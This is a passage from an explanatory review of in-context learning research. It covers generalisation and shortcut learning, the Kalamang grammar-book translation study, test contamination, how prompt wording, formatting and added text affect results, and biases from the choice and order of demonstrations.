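| A complete clause | "If the judge slept, the clerk left." / "The judge slept." | 87.2 | 42.2 |

In the last row, GPT-3 did worse than chance. It strongly tended to treat any clause inside a sentence as true, which the overall gap of 2.3 points does not show. Sixteen demonstrations are unlikely to have caused this tendency, and Si and colleagues think it most likely came from pretraining. So prompting can keep a model from learning the shortcuts in a new training set without removing the ones it already has.

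### Is it the prompting or the model?

Si and colleagues concede that their comparison changes the model along with the method. Their extra runs on PAWS suggest that the model matters a great deal. They used the same method, with 16 demonstrations, on text-davinci-001, an older GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, and its score fell 30 points, from 72.4% on QQP to 42.4% on PAWS. The much smaller text-curie-001 fell only 8 points, slightly less than code-davinci-002's 9.8, but its scores of 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS were both worse than guessing.

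Mueller and colleagues (2024) report similar results in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. They tested models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families on tasks that depend on sentence structure and found large differences between models under distribution shift. Training data and methods explained more of this variation than model size did, and models pretrained on code generalised better. Code-davinci-002 is a code model, so some of what Si and colleagues credit to prompting may come from pretraining on code.

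Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, used a better design for the narrower question of shortcuts. They compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with prompted LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion weights and with Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. The tasks were sentence inference, paraphrase and question answering. For each method they fitted a line through the origin,

$$\text{score on adversarial data} = \beta \times \text{score on ordinary data}$$

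so $\beta = 1$ means that nothing was lost. The prompted models came significantly closer to 1 than the fine-tuned ones, and Alpaca did slightly better than LLaMA. Their scores were lower overall, however.

A value below 1 could just mean that the adversarial questions are harder. Weber and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every model answered only adversarial questions and only the source of the examples changed. RoBERTa did far worse after training on ordinary examples than after training on adversarial ones, as expected if it had learned shortcuts. The source made only a small difference for the prompted models.

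This is to be expected, because a short prompt contains too little data to reveal a shortcut. Suppose a misleading cue, such as the word "not", matches the label 70% of the time. That pattern is obvious in 100,000 training examples. In 16 demonstrations, the cue would match the label about 11 times, and a coin flip would do at least that well in about one prompt in ten. Longer prompts should make such shortcuts easier to learn. Weber and colleagues' result is good evidence that few-shot prompts rarely teach a model new shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that prompted models are more accurate on hard data.

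### Tasks built to be unfamiliar

Pretraining data contains many examples of reading comprehension and paraphrase, which helps models with these tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, De Wynter (2025) tried to remove that help by testing four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) on nine tasks involving strings of artificial symbols, mazes and similar material. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with between 0 and 100 demonstrations in the prompt.

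The study borrows its definition of learning from computational learning theory. A learner sees examples from a distribution $P$ and then faces test data $E$ from a distribution $Q$. It has learned the task if

$$\Pr[\text{error on } E \le \epsilon] \ge 1 - \gamma$$

for whatever $Q$ the tester picks, where $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ are small tolerances. To vary $Q$, de Wynter generated the strings with a small random machine and changed its probabilities in steps. In some tasks this also made the inputs much longer, more than seven times as long in the case of reversed strings.

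The table lists the best accuracy for each task, averaged over models. It also lists the best result from three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network) for the tasks where the study reports one.

| Task | Question | Prompted models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Hamiltonian path | Is this route through a graph Hamiltonian (every point once)? | 89 | – |
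| Vending machine, check | Is this final balance right? | 81 | 84 |
| Parity | Is the number of zeros even? | 80 | 95 |
| Maze, complete | Do these moves join the two parts of the path? | 77 | – |
| Stack | Do these operations produce this string? | 73 | 72 |
| Maze, solve | Do these moves lead from start to exit? | 63 | – |
| Reversal | Is the second part the first part backwards? | 61 | 72 |
| Vending machine, sum | What is the final balance? | 16 | – |

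A very simple machine with a fixed amount of memory can do both pattern matching and maze-solving, but the models' accuracies on the two tasks are 31 points apart. This formal similarity may mean little for a language model, which has to read a maze as a line of text. The two vending-machine tasks, checking a balance and working one out, are stronger evidence that results don't always carry over, because they share the same rules and nearly the same input. A guess is right half the time on the checking task and almost never on the other, so the raw scores exaggerate the difference, but after correcting for chance the scores are still 0.62 for checking a balance and 0.16 for working one out. Testing only the first task would have led someone to badly overestimate a model's ability to do the second.

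More demonstrations helped with every main style of prompt, and average accuracy usually peaked at 50 to 100 of them. Some of that gain came from answering in the right format rather than from doing the task better. De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and with two demonstrations and no instruction, accuracy on a yes-or-no question could be as low as 9%, which is only possible if most answers were in the wrong format. The conventional methods had the advantage of learning from 2,000 examples.

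Accuracy fell as the test data moved away from the demonstrations. De Wynter measured this drop by the slope of a fitted line, which was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, at −1.4, compared with −0.4 to −0.5 for the other main styles. Chain of thought was also the best style on four of the nine tasks, so the prompt that looks best on familiar data may lose the most accuracy on new data. The evidence for this is weak, because the slopes varied so much that the standard deviation for chain of thought, 1.9, is larger than the slope itself. The extra sensitivity of chain of thought was also hard to see when de Wynter left out badly formatted answers, so part of it may be a failure to finish in the right format.

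De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but a weak form of it. But the definition is strict. The conventional methods also got worse under distribution shift on every task except parity, so by this standard they mostly hadn't learned either.

None of the four models is current, and de Wynter deliberately left out reasoning models, guessing that they would do better but show the same kinds of weakness. Petty and colleagues (2026) tested some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used software to generate new grammars of up to 500 rules and asked the models whether strings of up to 50 symbols fit them. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, which suggests they understood the task, but not across the whole range. The results aren't directly comparable with de Wynter's, because these models worked from stated rules,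 whereas most of de Wynter's prompts made models rely on examples. In both studies, though, success on an easy version of a task was a poor guide to performance on a larger one.

### Why some new tasks are within reach

In one side experiment, de Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random ones. Accuracy started very low, but with enough demonstrations it came close to what a proper instruction achieved. An instruction loses influence as demonstrations accumulate, and Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) show in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that under certain assumptions this holds even for an instruction unlike any in pretraining.

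That result covers strange instructions for a task that was included in pretraining. Tong and colleagues suggest that a model may also succeed at a task that wasn't included, if there is a plan that splits it into familiar steps. For instance, checking a vending machine's balance is a series of small additions and subtractions. But errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps correctly only 67% of the time, if the errors are independent. This would help explain why models manage short strings and small grammars first.

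Pretraining also has to contain the right variety of tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) argues that pretraining on many similar tasks can lead a transformer to learn a specialised method that works on new tasks only if they resemble the old ones. De Wynter's most extreme test supports the need for some pretraining. A small model with random weights scored zero on all five tasks tried, however many demonstrations it had.

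### Learning a language from one book

One striking claim that models can learn something new from a prompt concerns Kalamang, a newly documented language with almost no text online. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2024) put a Kalamang grammar book in the prompt, and language models could then translate to and from English to some degree. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) examined which part of the book made this translation possible. They also objected that the original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, so they combined them into one set of 100.

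The book is about 500 pages long. Most of it is explanation, and less than a fifth is Kalamang sentences or words with English translations. Aycock and colleagues separated the two and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored Gemini's translations with chrF++, which measures how closely their letters and words match a reference translation, on a scale up to 100.

| In the prompt | Approximate length (tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
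|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only, as in the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated examples with word-by-word grammatical notes | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A small selection of translated examples | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The prompt clearly helped Gemini, since its score for translation into Kalamang tripled, but most of the benefit came from the examples. With the 800-token prompt, Gemini scored higher than with the whole book in one direction and came within a point of the book's score in the other. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that the model used the explanations effectively for translation. In Nepali and Guarani, the example sentences alone led to scores up to 4 points higher than the full books did.

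Their figure of 0.7 points for what the explanations add to translation into Kalamang comes from comparing the whole book with the examples with grammatical notes. The book's lead grows to 3.6 points when it is compared with the plain examples, so either the explanations or the notes contain some useful grammar. The explanations alone also doubled the score achieved with no material, though part of this gain may come from Kalamang words they mention in passing.

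Gemini did use grammatical information when the task called for it and the information was in a usable form. Aycock and colleagues asked it to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and gave it a plain list of the language's features, such as its word order. It scored up to 8 points higher with this list than with the whole book, where the linguist's prose was harder to apply than the list's shorter, more explicit rules.

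A small translation model fine-tuned on the same examples scored within 0.2 points of Gemini with the book when translating into Kalamang. Gemini had therefore learned from its prompt roughly what ordinary training could extract from those sentences. It was still far from fluent, but it had learned new material, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompts only call up tasks a model already knows. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same small selection of examples, scored only 15.0 into Kalamang, so the result depends on the model as well as the method.

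### When the test was in the training data

Contamination means that a model has met the test data, or something very close to it, in pretraining. If it has memorised a fraction $m$ of the answers and would get a fraction $a$ of the rest right, its score is

$$\text{observed accuracy} = m + (1 - m)\,a$$

Contamination makes a model look more accurate and can also make it look more robust. For example, a model might have a real accuracy of 80% on familiar data and 60% on shifted data. If 30% of both test sets leaked into its training data and it answers every leaked example correctly, it scores 86% and 72%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. If the same share of only the shifted set leaked, it scores 80% and 72%, and the gap is 8 points.

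HANS, PAWS and MRQA, the datasets in Si and colleagues' comparison, had been public since 2019, so GPT-3's web training data may have included them even if they were new to the fine-tuned RoBERTa. GPT-3 could also answer about 74% of the questions in TriviaQA, one of the MRQA sources, without the passage, so a high score there does not necessarily show that it used the passage. However, GPT-3 scored only 42% on one HANS category, which makes it unlikely that it had memorised that dataset.

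Negative results may instead be too pessimistic. A task that could not have leaked into the training data is usually also one where a model's legitimate knowledge is useless, and de Wynter warns that scores on artificial strings may understate what models can do with ordinary language. A low score on an altered version of a well-known problem could mean that the model cannot learn the new version, or that it is answering the old one from memory. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) observe that models do worse on less standard versions of familiar tasks, and they draw their problems at random to avoid standard ones.

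Randomly generated examples can still test a familiar task. De Wynter's strings were new, but parity and Hamiltonian paths are textbook problems, and a model's training data may include many explanations of how to solve them. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the test examples, so a score well above 95% would suggest that the test set was in a model's training data. The highest score was 96%, which makes leaked answers unlikely but can't rule out a memorised method.

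A simpler check shows that Gemini can't have known much Kalamang beforehand. Without any material in the prompt, it scored 11.0 when translating into the language, less than the 18.9 from replacing each word separately. Later models may have trained on the book and the test sentences, which would make a repeat of the experiment harder to interpret. The private messages that Kossen and colleagues used are less likely to end up in training data while they stay private.

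Researchers can examine the problem more directly when they know what data a model was trained on. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from different points in training, which let them track how in-context learning changed during training. They concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training data but is not a general procedure that works independently of those data. This conclusion fits the uneven results on new tasks better than either extreme does, although the Pythia models are small and old by current standards.

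The best protection for someone choosing a prompt is their own test set, drawn from the setting where they will use the prompt and never posted online. They should also score each type of input separately, since GPT-3 scored 75% on HANS overall but between 42% and 97% depending on the kind of sentence.

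## How much do wording and formatting change the answers?

Even a private test set measures a model's accuracy with only one prompt template at a time. Rewording or reformatting the prompt may change the same model's score on the same questions. In studies from 2023 and 2024, such changes sometimes moved accuracy by tens of percentage points, though crude scoring caused part of the difference. In newer models, average accuracy moves much less, but the answers to individual questions still change.

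### Searching for the best and worst format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a tool that measures the effect of formatting alone. It treats a template as a series of fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break, joins the fields. A small grammar lists the permitted values of each part and several ways to number answer options. FormatSpread makes new templates by changing separators, spacing, capitals and numbering, but not the words, so it treats "Passage: … || Answer: …" and "PASSAGE - … || ANSWER - …" as equivalent. It keeps the demonstrations and their order fixed because order has its own effects.

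The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i)$$

To compute it exactly for 320 formats and 1,000 test inputs, a model would have to answer 320,000 prompts. FormatSpread needs far fewer because it spends most of its effort on formats that might turn out to be the best or the worst:

1. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible accuracies, given the answers so far.
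2. It draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the format with the highest draw.
3. It runs that format on 20 new test inputs and updates its distribution.

Halfway through the budget, Thompson sampling starts picking the lowest draw instead, to find the worst format. With 51,200 answers, about a sixth of the full number, it came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same budget evenly among the formats came within 4 points.

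Sclar and colleagues tested 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2 13B. A search through 320 formats found a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for LLaMA-2 70B, and a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2 for GPT-3.5. The two models' figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers scored LLaMA by its label probabilities and GPT-3.5 by the text it wrote. The medians are closer than the maxima to what a user should expect, but even they overstate the risk, since two formats picked at random will usually differ less than the best and worst of 320.

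Tiny changes caused some of the largest differences. In a task where the model sorts passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing would score about 25%, so not knowing the answers can't explain the 4%. The colons probably made the model much more likely to choose one rare label, whatever the passage was about.

There seems to be no general rule for choosing a good format. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did about a third of the time, as would be expected if the three were in random order. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison between models can depend on the format. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the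 other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points with a different format.

### Rewording the instruction

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording as well. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for simple language tasks and harder reasoning tasks from BIG-bench Hard, and a person removed the faulty paraphrases. About 240 remained for each language task and 175 for each reasoning task. They tested up to 16 open models on these paraphrases and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

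The paraphrases changed which model looked best. On one reasoning task, T0pp came first out of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. To compare two rankings, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. In 15 of 25 tasks, $\tau$ was negative for at least one pair of paraphrases, meaning their rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on.

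Some rankings of closely matched models would reverse by chance alone. The 175 paraphrases give over 15,000 possible pairs, and each score came from only 100 test inputs, so its standard error is up to 5 points. Kendall's $W$ is a fairer summary because it measures agreement among all the paraphrases at once, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the language tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the reasoning tasks. A single instruction was therefore a poor basis for ranking models on the language tasks but a reasonable one on most of the others.

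Changing a single word also affected accuracy, in ways that were hard to predict. In one task, the model had to give a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy by 46 points on average but lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, a smaller model from the same family, by 28.

Wording and formatting matter less when a developer controls the prompt template, because the developer can search for a good one and keep it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a model's best score for that use. When users write their own prompts, the average score is more informative. On a rhyming task, Vicuna 13B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 15% on average.

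Another of their rhyming results looks suspicious. When asked which of two words rhymes with a third, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was right 8% of the time if a comma came before the two options and 85% if a colon did. Random guessing would be right half the time. Either the comma made the model tend to choose the wrong word, which would be strange, or the scoring script often failed to recognise its answers.

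### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. For multiple-choice questions, earlier work often used likelihood scoring, which picks the permitted answer with the highest probability without letting the model write anything. For open questions, a program typically looked for the answer in a fixed form. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it would give the correct answer in a different form.

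Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They compared the older scoring methods with a language-model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether a model's written reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma-2 9B's accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

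Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means that every template gave the same order.

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

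The first two columns are the fair comparison, because the last adds three proprietary models. Those models scored well above the open ones on ARC-Challenge, so they would rank above the rest with almost any template. For the four open models on GPQA Diamond, the correlation was only 0.50 even with the judge.

A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, rankings were about as stable as with the judge (0.96 for both). It is unclear how much of the improvement elsewhere came from scoring alone, because a model that writes a reply may work through the question first, while likelihood scoring requires a label immediately. Anyone who uses label probabilities directly, as in the film-review example, still has to deal with their sensitivity to wording and formatting, because there is no written reply for a judge to read.

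The judge is also a prompted model, so its own instructions could affect the scores. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, but that doesn't test the wording of the instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this on 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge saw each item under two instructions, one of which might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so each one also received the same prompt twice. The cost of rewording is then

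$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

Agreement fell by 18.1 points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, by 5.7 when they judged factual accuracy, by 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and by 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 2 points as the smallest drop that matters in practice. After they allowed for similarities between models from the same company, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded it. A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its rating, and when the researchers reduced the ratings to high or low, the drop for coherence shrank to 7.4 points. Nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant exactly the same thing, so the drops may partly reflect small differences in meaning.

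These results matter more for judges that give ratings than for Hua and colleagues' judge, which was given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it. They also ran a check that avoids the problem, in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
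|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |

In tests by Hua and colleagues, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template for 24 of the 50 GPQA Diamond questions. Automatic scoring can't be the cause, because people graded the answers, and neither can random sampling, which was switched off. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which fits their results on ARC-Challenge but not on GPQA Diamond.

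Like the strict accuracy score, though, this figure falls as the number of versions grows. If each of 12 templates had an independent 5% chance of producing an unusual outcome, only 54% of questions would be consistent. The sample of 50 is also small, so the true figure for GPQA Diamond could plausibly be from 38% to 66%. Wording still has a real effect under human grading, and the effect seems to be larger on harder questions.

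### Stable accuracy, changing answers

Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by only half a point between templates, yet one question in seven in the human study didn't have a consistent outcome. Accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual outcomes change because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. If a new template makes 50 of its right answers wrong and 50 of its wrong answers right, its accuracy is still 80%, even though the outcome changed on 100 questions.

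| | Right with new template | Wrong with new template | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with old template | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Wrong with old template | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 100 outcomes, or 10%, have changed. In general, if a share $a$ of the questions goes from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $b - a$, while the share of changed outcomes is $a + b$. The number of prediction flips may be higher, since the table doesn't show when one wrong answer replaces another.

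Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in much newer models. They put irrelevant text before the questions rather than rewording them, using about 10,000 tokens of made-up words built from random letters. They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and asked each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. They turned reasoning off, or set it to its lowest level for models that didn't allow that.

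For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the share of right answers with the text minus the share without it. The average of $\Delta_i$ is the ordinary change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also report instability, which is the average of $|\Delta_i|$, so gains and losses don't cancel, and worst-tail degradation, which is the average drop among the tenth of questions where accuracy falls most. In the example above, the change in accuracy is 0 and instability is 10%. Worst-tail degradation is 50%, because the worst hundred questions include all 50 that went from right to wrong and 50 that didn't change. Random sampling would push both measures above zero even if the text had no effect, so Zhang and colleagues estimate that noise and subtract it.

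Here are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
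| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The nonsense barely changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average accuracy, but accuracy on its worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 16 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning. Average accuracy also shifted in some cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on a set of short factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA Diamond.

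On MMLU-Pro, results were no more likely to change on ambiguous questions than on clear ones, so a tester couldn't solve the problem by throwing out bad questions. The changes in one model also had an average correlation of 0.00 with those in another. Results did tend to change more on questions a model was already unsure about, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse. The effect of a template also depends on the question. Sadrieh attributes 54% of the variability on individual inputs to the interaction between template and input.

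Zhang and colleagues found that adding made-up words to a prompt made answers less stable. Such words are unusual in real prompts, so the team also tested GPT-5.4 with random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions, which caused instability too. Longer additions caused more instability, but even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect.

Reasoning made the models' answers more stable. When GPT-4.1 wrote a chain of thought, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail drop from 19.7 to 6.4. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, though going from medium to high effort did not further reduce the worst-tail drop. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no new arithmetic mistakes, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

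### Do scale and tuning make models less sensitive?

The broadest evidence that they do comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who tested 50 open models. They looked at how combinations of words in a question affect the model's score for the right answer, which they call $v$. In "He is a green hand", the last two words together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. To isolate their joint effect, Qin and colleagues mask words and combine the resulting scores:

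$$I_{\text{green, hand}} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither})$$

The same method extends to larger groups of words. They then switched to a template with different capitals or separators and measured how much each important effect changed, from $I$ to $I'$:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

The sensitivity score is 0 if the effect stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. Model averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and instruction-tuned models were nearly always less sensitive than their base versions. Models that use all their weights for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Adding demonstrations also reduced sensitivity, and for most models the first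 one reduced it the most.

These are large numbers for formatting changes. An average of 1.27 would result if every effect grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important effects were unstable. Qin and colleagues see this as hidden instability, but the measure may also be picking up many changes that don't affect the answer. It correlates with output consistency across models, but someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often its answers change.

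Other results make scale and tuning look less helpful. Sclar and colleagues found that neither size, instruction tuning nor more demonstrations eliminated the spread. With five demonstrations instead of one, the maximum spread for LLaMA-2 70B fell only from 88 to 84 points. This doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, since sensitivity can fall without disappearing. In *JudgeSense*, the loss from rewording on factual accuracy was 6.0 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.2 for 14B and 4.4 for 32B. On relevance, the 14B model was clearly the steadiest. These results cover only one family of models, but they show no consistent benefit from size.

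Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that further training after pretraining can make models less stable. It raised instability from 3.7 to 6.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 6.7 to 8.4 in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's worst-tail drop also rose, from 24.5 to 40.7. In OLMo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning barely changed accuracy but made the model considerably less stable. The next stage, which trained it on preferences between answers, raised both accuracy and instability.

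The results may disagree partly because each group changed different things. Instruction tuning shows a model many ways to phrase a request, so the model could well learn to treat templates alike without learning to ignore a page of nonsense. The measure may also matter, because Zhang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct option for these open models. If tuning makes a model put nearly all its probability on one option, a change of answer might move that figure from 95% to 5%, compared with 60% to 40% for a base model that spreads its probability more evenly. Measured instability would then rise even if answers changed no more often.

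Stronger models also gave more consistent answers to Faghih and colleagues' paraphrased questions, though their answers still sometimes changed with the wording. People worried about wording can therefore reasonably choose a larger or newer model, but they still need to test it with several versions of their own prompt.

### Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Two prompts with the same meaning are still different sequences of tokens, and nothing in a transformer guarantees that they will produce the same probabilities. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to show where they diverge. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for the two prompts at some layer, and $p$ the probability of the correct next token. If the states are close together,

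$$|\log p(h_1) - \log p(h_0)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log p(h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two states. If either is close to zero, the two prompts must get nearly the same probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The first factor shrank too little to offset this, so the bound rose. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly brought pictures of the same kind closer together in its first three stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

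This is suggestive at best. The answers can be similar even when the upper bound on their difference is large, and the approximation is only reliable over short distances. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. For the classifier, Liu and Chu rescaled every vector to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling, and it may partly reflect longer vectors in later layers.

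Forcing the two prompts' hidden states to match at a chosen layer also reduced sensitivity, which is unsurprising because the inputs to the later layers then differ much less. A more useful finding is that the template usually influenced the model's raw token scores more than the question did. All the models tested were small, with at most 4 billion weights.

Ambiguity offers a simpler explanation for some cases. On the Bayesian account, a prompt can leave two tasks almost equally probable, so a small change in wording may change which one is more probable. The results in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. The study gave Qwen-plus 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and had another model score the replies out of 100. When an instruction's average score was higher, its scores also varied less between versions. Rewriting prompts with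 technical terms and explicit instructions reduced the variation by 40.7% on coding tasks.

High scores and low variation are linked partly by arithmetic, since an instruction that averages 98 out of 100 has little room to vary. Some of the rewrites also added vagueness, typos or unrelated background, so they weren't all equivalent to the original. The coding result is more useful because it suggests that making a vague prompt more specific can make it less sensitive.

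## How do the choice and order of examples bias the answers?

Even with a fixed template, the user must choose and order the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion weights two labelled film reviews, one negative and one positive. The model labelled 88.5% of the test reviews correctly when the negative review came first, but only 51.3%, about chance, when the positive one did. In another test, with four demonstrations, accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on their order.

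Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, traces this dependence on order to two parts of the standard design. Positional encoding marks each token's place in the text. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting a token's hidden state, so the first demonstration can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. Fine-tuning has no such built-in asymmetry because its loss is a sum over the examples, which is the same in any order.

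### Three biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues explain much of the variation by three biases, which they call majority label bias, recency bias and common token bias.

Majority label bias is a tendency to give the most frequent label in the prompt. A single demonstration's label is automatically the majority, and GPT-3 often repeated it. On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 topics, adding one demonstration lowered the small model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%.

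It is reasonable for a model to favour the majority answer somewhat. If three out of four randomly chosen reviews are positive, positive reviews are probably more common, and a statistician who started with no opinion would estimate a 67% chance that the next one is positive. Recency bias, a preference for answers near the end of the prompt, cannot be justified this way. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the small model predicted Negative nearly 90% of the time.

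The same biases affected open-ended questions. When Zhao and colleagues gave the small model four demonstrations and then asked it for facts, half of its answers repeated one from the prompt, although a repeat was correct only a quarter of the time. The model overused the last two answers more than the first two.

Common token bias comes from pretraining and occurs even without demonstrations. GPT-3 chose "book" as a DBPedia topic 11 times as often as "artist", although the dataset has equal numbers of both. Across the topics, GPT-3 tended to choose a label more often if its name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

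The combined effect is usually to shift the probabilities towards some answers. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave Positive a probability above 50% even for many bad reviews. Good reviews still generally got higher probabilities than bad ones, so accepting Positive only at 68% or above would have given the right answer 94% of the time. However, it is hard to find that threshold without labelled data.

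### Contextual calibration, step by step

Contextual calibration estimates the shift by giving the model an input with nothing to judge. (Despite the name, it is not a form of confidence calibration.) The procedure is:

1. Keep the whole prompt, but replace the test input with an empty one, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability $p_{\text{cf}}(y)$ that the model gives each label $y$. An unbiased model would give every label the same probability.
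3. For each real test input $x$, divide the probability of each label by the recorded one.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

If the results are rescaled to add up to 1, the corrected probabilities are

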